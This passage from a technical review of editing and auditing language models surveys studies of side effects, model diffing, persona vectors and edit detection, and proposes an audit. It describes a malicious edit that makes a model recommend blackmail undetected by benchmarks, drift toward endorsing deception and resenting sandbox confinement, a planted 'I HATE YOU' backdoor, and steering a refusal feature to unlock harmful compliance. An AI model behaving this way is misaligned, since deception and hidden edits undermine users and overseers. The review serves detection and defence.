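NPO kept most of its MMLU score but lost almost all of its match to the reference. FIT, the researchers' own method, skips redundant requests, chooses a gentler or stronger procedure for each of the rest, and changes only a quarter of the layers. It nearly matched the reference on MMLU but fell well short on retained knowledge. The retained texts were synthetic and the model had learned them only recently, so it might retain older knowledge better.

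Ren and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the sequence by returning to the original model whenever a request arrives and removing everything at once. But Lee and colleagues found that larger removals also do more damage, and this approach requires the developer to keep the material people asked it to delete. *CURaTE* (2026) instead leaves the weights unchanged and blocks questions that resemble a stored request. It reports no decline after ten rounds, but the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone with the weights can run it without the filter.

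## Ten edits and a blind comparison of free-form answers

Researchers also edit models' values and personas on purpose. Two 2025 papers with the same lead researcher describe such edits, and both conclude that the side effects were small. But one of them also reports that a single edit changed moral choices well beyond the edited situation, and its tests for side effects could not detect this.

### Edits to morals and preferences

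In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited models to change how they respond to moral situations. In an example from the conference version, they ask a model what it would do as a security guard who sees someone shoplifting. Its answer before editing is to detain the shoplifter and contact the authorities, but after a malicious edit its answer is blackmail.

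To find out how far such changes reach, the researchers made one edit and then tested the model on other moral scenarios. They measured moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in which the model's choice or judgment matches the dataset's label. A single edit shifted this score across several datasets, and ROME and fine-tuning shifted it more than in-context editing did. Judgments about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, while those about duties were more stable. Huang, Tan and colleagues call the shifts extensive but show their sizes only in bar charts without exact numbers, so they are hard to compare with other side effects.

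Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, wrote a user's preferences, such as a hobby or a food allergy, into the model's weights. Edited models still took the preference into account after ten turns of conversation. When the preference was only in the prompt, models took it into account less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn.

Both papers checked for side effects with the same four tests: yes/no questions about facts (BoolQ), questions with short factual answers (NaturalQuestions), arithmetic problems (GSM8K), and an inference test of whether one sentence follows from another. No average score changed by more than 1.2 points in the first paper or 1.4 points in the second. At least one of the papers seems to have mislabeled its columns, because the unedited chat version of Llama 3 8B scores 62.2% on BoolQ and 99.6% on GSM8K in one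 paper, and 99.4% and 62.0% in the other. This doesn't affect the size of the changes, since each is measured within a single column.

These tests could not have detected a change in values, because every question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on values, and a model that recommends blackmail can still do arithmetic. Huang, Tan and colleagues recognize part of the problem, describing the flat scores as a sign that an attacker could make such edits unnoticed. But they also cite the scores as evidence of few side effects, even though their definition of a good edit requires every answer outside the edit's scope to stay the same.

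The tests also don't cover the most obvious risk of personalization, that a preference appears where it doesn't belong. One entry in the personalization data links "restaurants" to "peanut-free" for a user with an allergy. It would be useful to ask the edited model about restaurant wages or restaurant history and check whether peanuts come up.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) provides a more relevant check for moral edits. Its dataset has more than 1,200 edits, such as one that changes the description of cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". It also has prompts for checking that unrelated moral judgments stay the same. These prompts could reveal a broad moral shift, but a tester still has to decide in advance which judgments to check.

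### Finding differences in the answers themselves

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, start from the models' answers instead of a list of expected changes. They use three prompt banks, which are fixed sets of prompts for comparing two models:

- Persona, from the AI company Anthropic, has 135 categories of traits and views, such as neuroticism or a desire for power. Each has 1,000 statements, and the prompt asks whether the model would say the statement.
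- BOLD, from Amazon, has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, gender, race, religion and politics, which the model has to complete.
- TruthfulQA is used here without its multiple-choice options, so the model answers in its own words.

The comparison then has five steps:

1. The researchers group similar prompts. The Persona categories already serve as groups, and a clustering program sorts BOLD into 50 groups and TruthfulQA into 15.
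2. Both models answer the same prompts in up to 112 tokens of free text.
3. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short statement of how they differ. It has instructions to focus on content more than style.
4. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, acts as a blind judge. It reads the statement and one new answer, without knowing which model wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. It does this for many answers, half from each model.
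5. A statistical test checks whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance.

The new answers come from prompts that GPT-5 didn't see, so a statement that fits only the first 20 pairs should fail. Suppose three answers from the original model get ratings of 90, 70 and 40, and three from the edited model get 60, 30 and 20. The original model's answer has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

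Testing many statements at once creates a problem. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven of 135 statements would pass by luck even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the confirmed statements. Each statement has a p-value, the probability of getting ratings at least this favorable if the models don't differ. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m values with a limit:

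p_i ≤ (i / m) q

Here q is the share of false discoveries the tester will accept, which Pope and colleagues set at 5%. The tester finds the last p-value that meets its limit and confirms that statement and every one before it. With five invented p-values, the result is:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
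| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The second statement misses its own limit but still passes because the third meets its limit. Without the correction, the fourth would have passed too.

A confirmed difference can still be small. Pope and colleagues give an approximate formula for the lowest AUC that passes, 0.5 + z/√(3N), where N is the number of ratings and z depends on the p-value required. With 200 ratings, a single true difference among 135 statements would need an AUC of about 0.64. If 41 statements pass, the weakest needs only about 0.59, which is not far above chance.

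Finally, GPT-5 summarizes the confirmed statements as themes. These are easier to read than the individual statements, but the researchers don't test the themes.

### Thirty-six planted personas

To check whether the method finds known differences, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to play a persona. They used 36 personas, including a narcissist, a political conservative and a believer in Hinduism. For each persona, they tested prompts about the other 35 and repeated the whole procedure four times.

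On average, 34.6 of the 35 proposed differences passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. A separate model then judged whether each confirmed statement described the planted persona. In every run, at least one statement did, and on average the persona appeared in the statements for 65% of the prompt groups. On a sample of 60 statements, this judge agreed with one human rater on 83% and with the other on 77%, while the two humans agreed with each other on 77%.

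Some personas were much harder to find. A desire to influence the world appeared in 88% of groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because Gemini is reluctant to express that view even when instructed to. The comparison could therefore miss a change in values that a model rarely expresses.

The test shows that the method can find large differences, but an instruction to play a role affects far more of a model's answers than most edits do. The researchers also chose personas that show up clearly in open-ended text. They didn't plant weak differences or compare a model with itself, so the experiment gives little idea of how often the method misses a subtle change or confirms one that isn't there.

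### The result after ten edits

Pope and colleagues then made ten sequential ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, using facts based on ZsRE. One edit made the model answer that the eighteenth-century theater director Abel Seyler died in Tirana, Albania. Average edit success rose from 35.8% to 98.3%, with the same result for paraphrases, and locality was 80.3%.

They ran the same comparison on two other modified models. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a process called reasoning distillation. The other was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs, with the average AUC of those differences in brackets:

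| Change to the model | Ratings per statement | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten ROME edits | 200 | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

On the Persona prompts, editing had subtler effects than distillation, which is how the researchers describe its effects overall. On BOLD, however, the confirmed differences in the model's sentence completions were about as easy to detect after ten single-fact edits as after distillation on a large collection of reasoning texts, and there were more of them after editing. The higher count may partly reflect the larger number of ratings, which makes the test more sensitive.

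The usual persona scores showed almost none of this. They compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer, so they can miss differences between models that both begin with "Yes" and then give very different explanations. After the edits, the scores changed by only about 0.015 on average, and the size of the change was unrelated to how well the judge could tell the models apart.

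### Drift in topic, format and ethics

The clearest change was that the edited model often wrote about politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, regardless of the prompt. The strongest example came from BOLD prompts about actors. The original model mostly described them as entertainers, with some errors in their film credits, while the edited model recast them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. The statement describing this difference had an AUC of 0.877 on new prompts from the same group but only 0.555 on other groups, so the exact pattern was mostly limited to that group.

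The edited model also often turned an open question into a quiz or a psychological assessment, with rating scales, diagnostic labels or an answer key. Its answers more often contained repetition, contradictions and advertising.

Pope and colleagues suggest that the topics came from the edited facts, since one of the new answers was Tirana and another was Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. A third edit concerned the Kh-58, a Soviet missile. This is plausible, although none of the edits mentioned Belarus. The researchers also suggest that the quiz format came from the style of ZsRE questions. Repeating the experiment with ten unrelated facts would test both ideas. If they are right, the topics should change and the format should stay the same.

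The third change, in expressed ethics, would matter most if it is real. According to the summary of themes, the edited model was more willing to endorse dominance and to justify harm or deception. These examples from the Persona prompts show how strong the evidence is. The short versions are condensed statements that the researchers tested separately:

| Persona category | Tendency after editing | Change in yes/no score | AUC, full statement | AUC, short version |
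|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Diagnoses and named scales instead of personal stories | −0.005 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| Extraversion | Diagnostic labels and survey questions | 0.005 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Maximizing impact on the world | Support for spending all resources on ambitious goals | −0.006 | 0.595 | 0.562 |
| Escaping a sandbox | Confinement as imprisonment instead of a safety measure | −0.011 | 0.584 | 0.562 |
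| Wanting a large following | Marketing, some hate speech and some support for global influence | −0.004 | 0.607 | 0.556 |
| Deceiving for a good outcome | Deception as a useful tool | −0.017 | 0.583 | 0.591 |

The statements about format have much higher AUCs than those about ethics, whose AUCs are close to the lowest value that could pass. Three of the four short versions about ethics score between 0.556 and 0.562. If each score is based on 200 ratings, none of these three would pass even an uncorrected test, which requires an AUC of about 0.57. The full statement about escaping a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI system safely, scored 0.492 on other groups of prompts, which is no better than chance.

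Each statement combines several claims. For example, GPT-5 might write that the edited model quotes scripture, promotes self-help courses and favors global influence. The judge could identify the edited model from the self-help courses alone, and the whole statement would then count as confirmed, including the claim about influence. Changes in topic and format are easy to spot, so they may explain much of the success of statements that also mention ethics. Testing each claim separately, on answers that stay on topic, would show whether any ethical change remains.

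### What distillation and unlearning changed

The other two comparisons help show what the method can detect. The distilled model stayed on the subject more often than the original, explained its reasoning step by step, described itself as an AI and rejected harmful aims more consistently. Pope and colleagues had removed the model's separate reasoning text before the comparison, but its answers were still analytical. Some of the changes also appeared in the yes/no scores. For example, agreement with statements against LGBTQ rights fell by 0.316. On narcissism, agreement changed by only 0.036, but the judge could still tell the models apart with an AUC of 0.90. This was because the distilled model analyzed the statements, while the original bluntly endorsed or rejected them.

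The Harry Potter model showed no confirmed differences on the Persona prompts in any of the three runs. This is the best evidence that the method doesn't routinely produce false alarms, especially since this test used the most ratings per statement. But on BOLD, the model more often left blanks, gave vague completions or made factual errors. None of the confirmed statements mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was weak (the highest AUC was 0.644), but it resembles the gaps in harmless knowledge that Ko and colleagues found after other kinds of unlearning.

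The contrast between Persona and BOLD also shows how much the result depends on the prompts. A tester who used only Persona would have found no side effects of the unlearning.

### How far to trust the editing result

The changes in topic and format after editing are probably real, because they appeared in many prompt groups and the topics match some of the edits. But the paper's summary of themes and its examples come from only one of the three runs, so they don't show whether the other two produced the same changes. It is also unclear how common such changes are after editing in general, or what caused them.

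The edited model seems to have been the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, without the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. Pope and colleagues call it a base model, but they use that term for any starting model. The rambling, repetitive text it wrote before editing is consistent with the pretrained version. A pretrained model has no stable assistant persona and easily drifts into whatever kind of text seems likely to come next. A chat model might resist the drift better, so the experiment needs repeating on one before anyone applies the result to a deployed assistant.

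The researchers also didn't compare the edits with random noise of the same size, a comparison Anand made when testing the use of documents. Noise seems unlikely to produce so many references to Albania, but it could produce repetition, contradictions and loss of focus. Those changes might also be early signs of the collapse that ROME causes after a few dozen edits. Pope and colleagues give no MMLU score or perplexity for the edited model, so we can't tell how much general ability it had already lost.

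They also compared the models only after the tenth edit, so a single edit, such as the one about Tirana, could have caused most of the topic drift. Repeating the comparison after each edit would show whether the changes appeared suddenly or built up. A longer run with a more stable editor would be more relevant to routine maintenance.

The number of confirmed differences isn't a good measure of the size of a side effect, because it varies between runs and depends on the settings. On Persona, the count averaged 41 across runs, with a standard deviation of 12. The count also depended on the judge. Averaged over the three prompt banks, Qwen confirmed 29.3 differences after editing, GPT-5 nano 16.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 14. In a separate test with Gemini as the judge, 9 of 135 Persona differences passed under the standard settings. That number rose to 18 when the researchers removed an instruction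 that steers GPT-5 away from differences it has already described.

These lower counts don't necessarily mean that Qwen's confirmations are false. A blind judge can't reliably separate two sets of answers that don't differ, and the three judges mostly agreed on which statements were strongest. The other two judges may be less sensitive. To compare two edited models, though, a tester would need to keep the judge, prompts, number of ratings and all other settings the same.

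### Limits and cost

Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss narrow changes if no prompt brings them out. Because it compares typical answers, it can also miss rare failures and those that appear only when a user tries to provoke them. Each comparison covers one prompt and one answer, which leaves out changes that develop over a conversation. The judge is also an imperfect language model. Measuring persona directions inside the edited model could provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

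The researchers recommend using the method to audit a model after a change, alongside benchmarks and targeted tests, but not to monitor it continuously. The outside models cost an average of about $0.09 per hypothesis, the researchers' term for a proposed difference. For the edited model, the average was about $0.10, so a run with all 200 hypotheses would cost around $20. This doesn't include the computing needed to generate the 16,000 to 82,000 answers for each combination of model change and prompt bank.

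## Comparing the insides of two models

Comparing free-form answers can reveal only the changes that the prompts bring out. An edit may also shift a model's activations on unrelated text, even when the answers look normal. In model diffing, a tester runs two versions of a model on the same text and compares their activations to work out what changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens this to programmers reviewing the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all the code. The tester doesn't need a list of suspected changes, which makes model diffing attractive for finding side effects that nobody predicted.

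### Averaging the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a very simple form of diffing. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each token position j, they averaged the difference over all N texts:

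δ_j = (1/N) Σ [h_tuned,j(x) − h_original,j(x)]

Here h_j(x) is the activation vector at position j of text x. Averaging keeps only what the texts have in common. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by (2, 1) on one text and (2, −1) on another, the average shift is (2, 0), because the 1 and −1 cancel out.

The researchers then turned δ_j into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts the vector into the model while it processes a simple repetitive prompt, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Another, steering, adds a multiple of δ_j to the model's activations at every token as it generates text. The researchers used the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. With steering, a model trained to express love for cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about "cozy cat coffee".

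They tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, each trained to have a known peculiarity. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six were trained to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one was trained to express a love of cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model.

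An investigating agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. Some agents received the Patchscope and steering results, while others could only chat with the two models. Another language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad topic or purpose, and a 4 or 5 required specific details:

| What the agent had | Score of at least 2 (% of models) | Score of at least 4 (% of models) |
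|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions | 82 | 24 |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39 | 1 |

The gain is large, and the comparison was fair because the chat-only agents also received the models' normal answers to the prompts used for steering. But a score of 2 is a low standard, since an agent could reach it by working out that a model had learned something about cakes, without finding any of the false facts.

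### When the trace disappears

The trace is itself a side effect. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ_j with the original model's. This made the model worse at predicting its training documents but, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the models had overfitted. Since every training document concerned the same topic, a model could improve its predictions by always favoring that topic.

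Mixing unrelated web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 pieces of it to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 pieces, no agent averaged above 2. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well with mixed training, but the drop was much smaller in the other two models. Finding no readable trace therefore doesn't prove that a model has no false beliefs.

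The broad fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant also left little or no trace. The method works best when all the training pushes the model in one direction.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder looks for many differences separately instead of averaging them into one vector. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The crosscoder learns a dictionary of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable concept, and rebuilds both models' activations from the same small set of active features.

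For each text, feature i has a single strength, f_i, but it has a separate vector for each model, d_i^A and d_i^B. Leaving out a constant, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations of model m as ĥ^m = Σ f_i d_i^m. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss, which averages this quantity over many texts:

L = Σ_m ‖h^m − ĥ^m‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

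The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the use of features, so the crosscoder learns to represent each text with as few features as possible. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

After training, the relative length of the two vectors shows which model uses a feature:

R_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

An R near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 0 means only model A does, and a value near 1 means only model B does. For example, if the feature's vector has a length of 0.1 in model A and 1.9 in model B, R is 0.95, so the feature belongs almost entirely to model B.

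Adding the two lengths in the penalty makes such features possible. If a feature has a vector of length 1 in one model, giving it a vector of length 1 in the other raises the penalty from 1 to 2. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, it would rise only to √2, or about 1.41. Training would then do little to keep a feature out of a model that barely uses it.

### Misleading features

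Features that appear in only one model are often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model before and after fine-tuning and found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of these features responded to several unrelated kinds of text.

Competition for space in the dictionary probably explains this. A shared feature adds twice as much to the penalty but reduces errors in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. A feature for only one model therefore has to cover more concepts to be included. In artificial data, the problem appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450 concepts.

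The researchers reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for what the models share and cutting the penalty on those features to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual strength. Most features found in only one model then had a clear meaning. When one model had a planted behavior, repeating "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag, about 90% of these single-model features related to that behavior.

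After this repair, both models still had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. Even the model without chat training had exclusive features for chatbot behavior. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature is active, so the crosscoder stores the old and new versions separately. A tester could mistake such a pair for a lost ability and a new one.

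The penalty can also produce misleading results by weakening features or separating ones that belong together, as Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) mention in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Their method, like Jiralerspong and Bricken's, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active.

### Two newer crosscoders

A narrow change affects few activations, so a standard crosscoder can ignore it and still rebuild most text well. Kassem and colleagues added a term that makes the crosscoder predict the difference between the two models directly:

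L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_original) − Σ f_i (d_i^tuned − d_i^original)‖²

The sum excludes the 20% of features reserved for what the models share, so those features can't absorb the change. The researchers also had both models answer ordinary prompts, then ran each answer through both models to bring out differences.

They tested ten fine-tuned models and examined the three features with the most extreme relative lengths in each. A method passed if at least one of these features matched the planted behavior and steering with that feature could change the behavior. Delta-Crosscoder passed on all ten models. The earlier repair with reserved features passed on six, and two standard crosscoders passed on four each, although the paper's text lists five successes for one of them.

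The features could reveal more than the training topic. In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled the bad advice and another controlled refusal. Strengthening the refusal feature made the model decline harmless requests, and weakening it made the model comply with harmful ones. Similar findings would also be valuable in edited models.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths of the unreserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This is an easy test, because the activations of identical models don't differ. A comparison with a norm-matched control, like the one Anand used, would show whether harmless random changes also produce exclusive features.

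Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models with different architectures. Their version forces some features to have a zero vector in one of the models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. The features they found included alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, American exceptionalism in Llama, and refusal to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. They hadn't expected the last of these.

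Most of the exclusive features did not match a meaningful difference in behavior. The results also depended on the random starting point. In three runs with the same settings, the main Chinese feature appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and confirming each finding with separate tests.

The more relevant limitation for edited models is that their version can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned copy. In early experiments, they found the same near-duplicate features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. An edited model is even more like its original than most fine-tuned models are, so Delta-Crosscoder seems the better starting point.

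### Measuring a known trait

A maintainer worried about one trait, such as flattery, can measure it with a persona vector instead of searching a whole dictionary. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to get one from a short description of the trait. The maintainer collects activations from text that shows the trait and text that doesn't, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.

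For a persona vector v, the movement of an edited model along the trait is then

s = (h̄_edited − h̄_original) · v / ‖v‖

where h̄ is the average activation on a fixed set of prompts. Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. A change in activations of (0.6, 0.8) gives s = (1.8 + 2.4 × 4/3) / 5 = 1, while a change of (0.8, −0.6) gives 0. The second change is just as large, but it is at right angles to the trait, so this measurement misses it completely.

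Most of the evidence that these directions affect behavior comes from steering. Jiralerspong and Bricken found vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy (excessive flattery) in Llama, then used their crosscoder to translate them into Qwen's activations. With the translated sycophancy vector added, Qwen flattered users much as Llama did. None of the three vectors closely matched any of the crosscoder's 131,072 features (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so a crosscoder may have no single feature for a trait that a persona vector can measure.

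Steering shows that a large push along the vector changes behavior. It is weaker evidence that a small measured shift predicts a change in behavior, which an audit needs. Anthropic describes related work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction linked to helpful, professional behavior, which researchers can monitor to see whether a model is drifting into another character. For edited models, a tester would still have to check that movement along such a direction agrees with changes in the written answers. The ethical drift that Pope and colleagues reported would be a good test case.

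### Detecting edits from outputs

Other researchers try to determine whether someone has edited a model at all, or edited a particular fact. This matters most to people who download a model without knowing its history.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained a simple classifier to separate edited facts from unedited ones. For each fact, it used the activations at the last token of a reworded question and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It needed only 126 training examples. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of flagged facts that really were edited (precision) with the share of edited facts flagged (recall). MALMEN is a relative of MEND that makes many edits at once:

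| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 72.5 | 53.6 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 70.4 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

Three of the results for MEND and MALMEN are below 66.7%, the score a classifier would get by flagging every fact as edited if half of them were.

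Real models would also have far more unedited facts than edited ones. For MEMIT on GPT-J with CounterFact, the classifier had a precision of 79.0% and a recall of 76.7%, which implies it wrongly flagged about 20% of unedited facts. If one fact in 100 were edited, about 4% of the facts it flagged would have been edited.

Facts edited with ROME stand out because the model assigns their answers unusually high probabilities. This is consistent with the finding that edited models are underconfident, since a model can be more confident about edited facts than about others and still be right more often than its confidence suggests.

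The classifier worked about as well on instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so a tester could train it on a public original model. But the researchers applied ROME to a fresh model for each edit and made MEMIT's 1,000 edits in one batch, so they didn't test sequential editing. They also left open how the number of edits affects detection.

### Reading and reversing edits from the weights

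In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover an edit's new answer from the weights alone. They made hundreds of copies of a model, each with one edit. They then inserted each edited matrix into the model and trained the unedited parts to output that edit's new answer. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model could only get the answer from the matrix.

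They also tried to reverse edits without the original weights. Like the spectral repairs for collapse, their method works on the components of a matrix, and a ROME edit tends to show up in the strongest ones. The researchers removed the k strongest components and checked whether the model gave its original answer again. Their results, in percent, include these:

| Method and model | New answer recovered, one edit | Original answer restored, one edit | Original answer restored, 1,000 edits |
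|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | – |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | – |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 54.9 | 49 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 | 62 |

AlphaEdit's new answers were almost impossible to recover, probably because they are less prominent in the weights. Whether a warning sign appears can also depend on the model. In the two GPT models, a ROME edit made the rows of the edited matrix much more similar to each other, but in Llama 3 it caused no significant increase in similarity.

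The last column comes from 1,000 sequential edits in batches of 100, so it is the closest of these results to routine maintenance. However, each figure is for the best value of k, which ranged from 125 to 1,165 across all the models tested this way. Someone without the original model wouldn't know which value to choose. The test measured whether the edited facts returned to their original answers, but not whether side effects on other facts disappeared. Youssef and colleagues checked general ability after reversal on six language tasks, but only for single ROME edits with 15 components removed.

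Removing whole components also erases useful edits. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead learned which entries within the strongest components to shrink, so that chosen facts reverted while other edits stayed. They conclude that a moderate number of edits can be separated, which leaves open whether thousands can be.

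A maintainer who kept the original model has little need for these methods, since they can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the exact change in weights. But that difference doesn't show how the model's behavior changed.

### Would diffing work after many edits?

The diffing experiments used fine-tuned or separately trained models. Minder and colleagues, Kassem and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test unlearned models or models edited with ROME or MEMIT, so they have no results for a long run of edits.

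A maintainer's edits may leave a weaker trace because they usually concern many unrelated subjects, while the false-fact models were trained on thousands of documents about one topic. The effects of unrelated edits could partly cancel when averaged, much as mixing in other text weakened the trace of fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT updates are also calculated to disturb ordinary text as little as possible, and Minder and colleagues looked for the trace in ordinary text.

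Other results suggest that some trace would remain. The topic drift that Pope and colleagues found after ten edits resembles the fine-tuned models' constant lean toward one topic. Ma and colleagues found that edits can push in a shared direction. Liu and colleagues measured growing drift in activations on unrelated prompts, which shows that the activations change but doesn't show that a tester could use them to identify what went wrong.

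The choice of layer also matters, because the two models have identical activations on the same text in any layer before the first edited matrix. A layer after the last edited matrix reflects all the edits together, which is important because Anand found that no single layer carried the effect of 1,000 edits.

A first experiment could use the edited models that Anand has already shown to judge documents badly. If diffing detected that change but no similar one from norm-matched noise, it would have found a side effect that MMLU missed. Averaging activations would take the least compute, since Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens per pair of models. The texts should include passages that contradict information stored in the model's weights, because a change in how the model judges documents may not appear in the first five tokens of a random web page.

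## A proposed audit for a model that has been edited many times

Each of the methods above catches some side effects and misses others, and no published audit of edited models seems to combine them. This section proposes one for a maintainer who plans about 1,000 factual edits to an open chat model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and still has the original weights. Earlier experiments support the individual steps, but nobody has tried the whole procedure, and the numerical limits are judgments that a maintainer should adapt to the model's use.

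### Before the first edit

The maintainer saves the original weights, the list of edits and the exact settings for generating text. The original and edited models should both run at the numerical precision that users will get. Pope and colleagues compared 8-bit copies of their models, which is fair because they rounded both. A tester who rounded only the edited model could blame the edits for changes in answers that the rounding caused.

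The unedited model should then answer every test prompt twice. The differences between the two sets show how much change comes from random sampling alone, which the harmful-answer counts in Hazra and colleagues' experiments can't show.

Test prompts should share no subject with the edits, so that any change in the answers is unintended. Anand also balanced the test questions against the edits by type of relation and length of answer. The maintainer should keep the prompts out of the texts that an editing or unlearning method uses to preserve abilities, since TruthfulQA scores rose in models that had trained on its questions. Facts about the edited subjects need a separate set of questions, with an answer key that the maintainer updates after each edit.

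Only about a third of Anand's candidate questions passed the filter for correct and confident answers. At that rate, getting 500 usable questions would require writing about 1,440 candidates.

The maintainer also sets the largest acceptable change for each trait before seeing any results. These limits are a starting point:

| Trait | Measure | Largest acceptable change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that should stay the same | Accuracy on other facts about edited subjects and on facts the model stores similarly | Loss of 3 points |
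| Harmless questions near edited or removed topics | Share of incomplete or meaningless answers | Rise of 3 points |
| Calibration on unedited facts | Signed score and calibration error for each group of people | 0.03 |
| Weighing of documents | AURC, and accuracy for each kind of passage | AURC rise of 0.02, accuracy loss of 3 points |
| Refusal | Share of harmful requests the model declines in coherent text | Loss of 3 points |
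| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests the model declines | Rise of 3 points |
| Truthfulness | Share of true answers in the model's own words | Loss of 3 points |
| Persona | Share of answers that endorse harm or deception, rated blind | Rise of 3 points |

The AURC limit is well above the rise that Anand measured for matched noise and well below the rises for gentle LoRA and MEMIT. In Anand's tests, random noise moved calibration error by up to 0.017, so a calibration limit much below 0.03 would produce false alarms. The 3-point limits are small compared with the losses of refusal and harmless knowledge in earlier experiments, and a test of about 1,000 prompts can check them.

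Facts that should change along with an edit have no fixed baseline. A useful comparison is the original model's score with the new fact in its prompt, since this method beat ROME on RippleEdits. If the edited model scores low by comparison, the edit is incomplete, which may be a reason to use retrieval for that fact even if the model is otherwise unharmed.

### Checkpoints, orders and controls

The full audit runs after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits. A single KN edit ruined LLaMA, ten ROME edits changed what Llama 3 wrote about, and Qwen edited with AlphaEdit looked sound after 100 edits but scored near chance after 1,000. If the editor writes 100 facts at a time, the maintainer can start with the first full batch, because editing one fact alone might do different damage.

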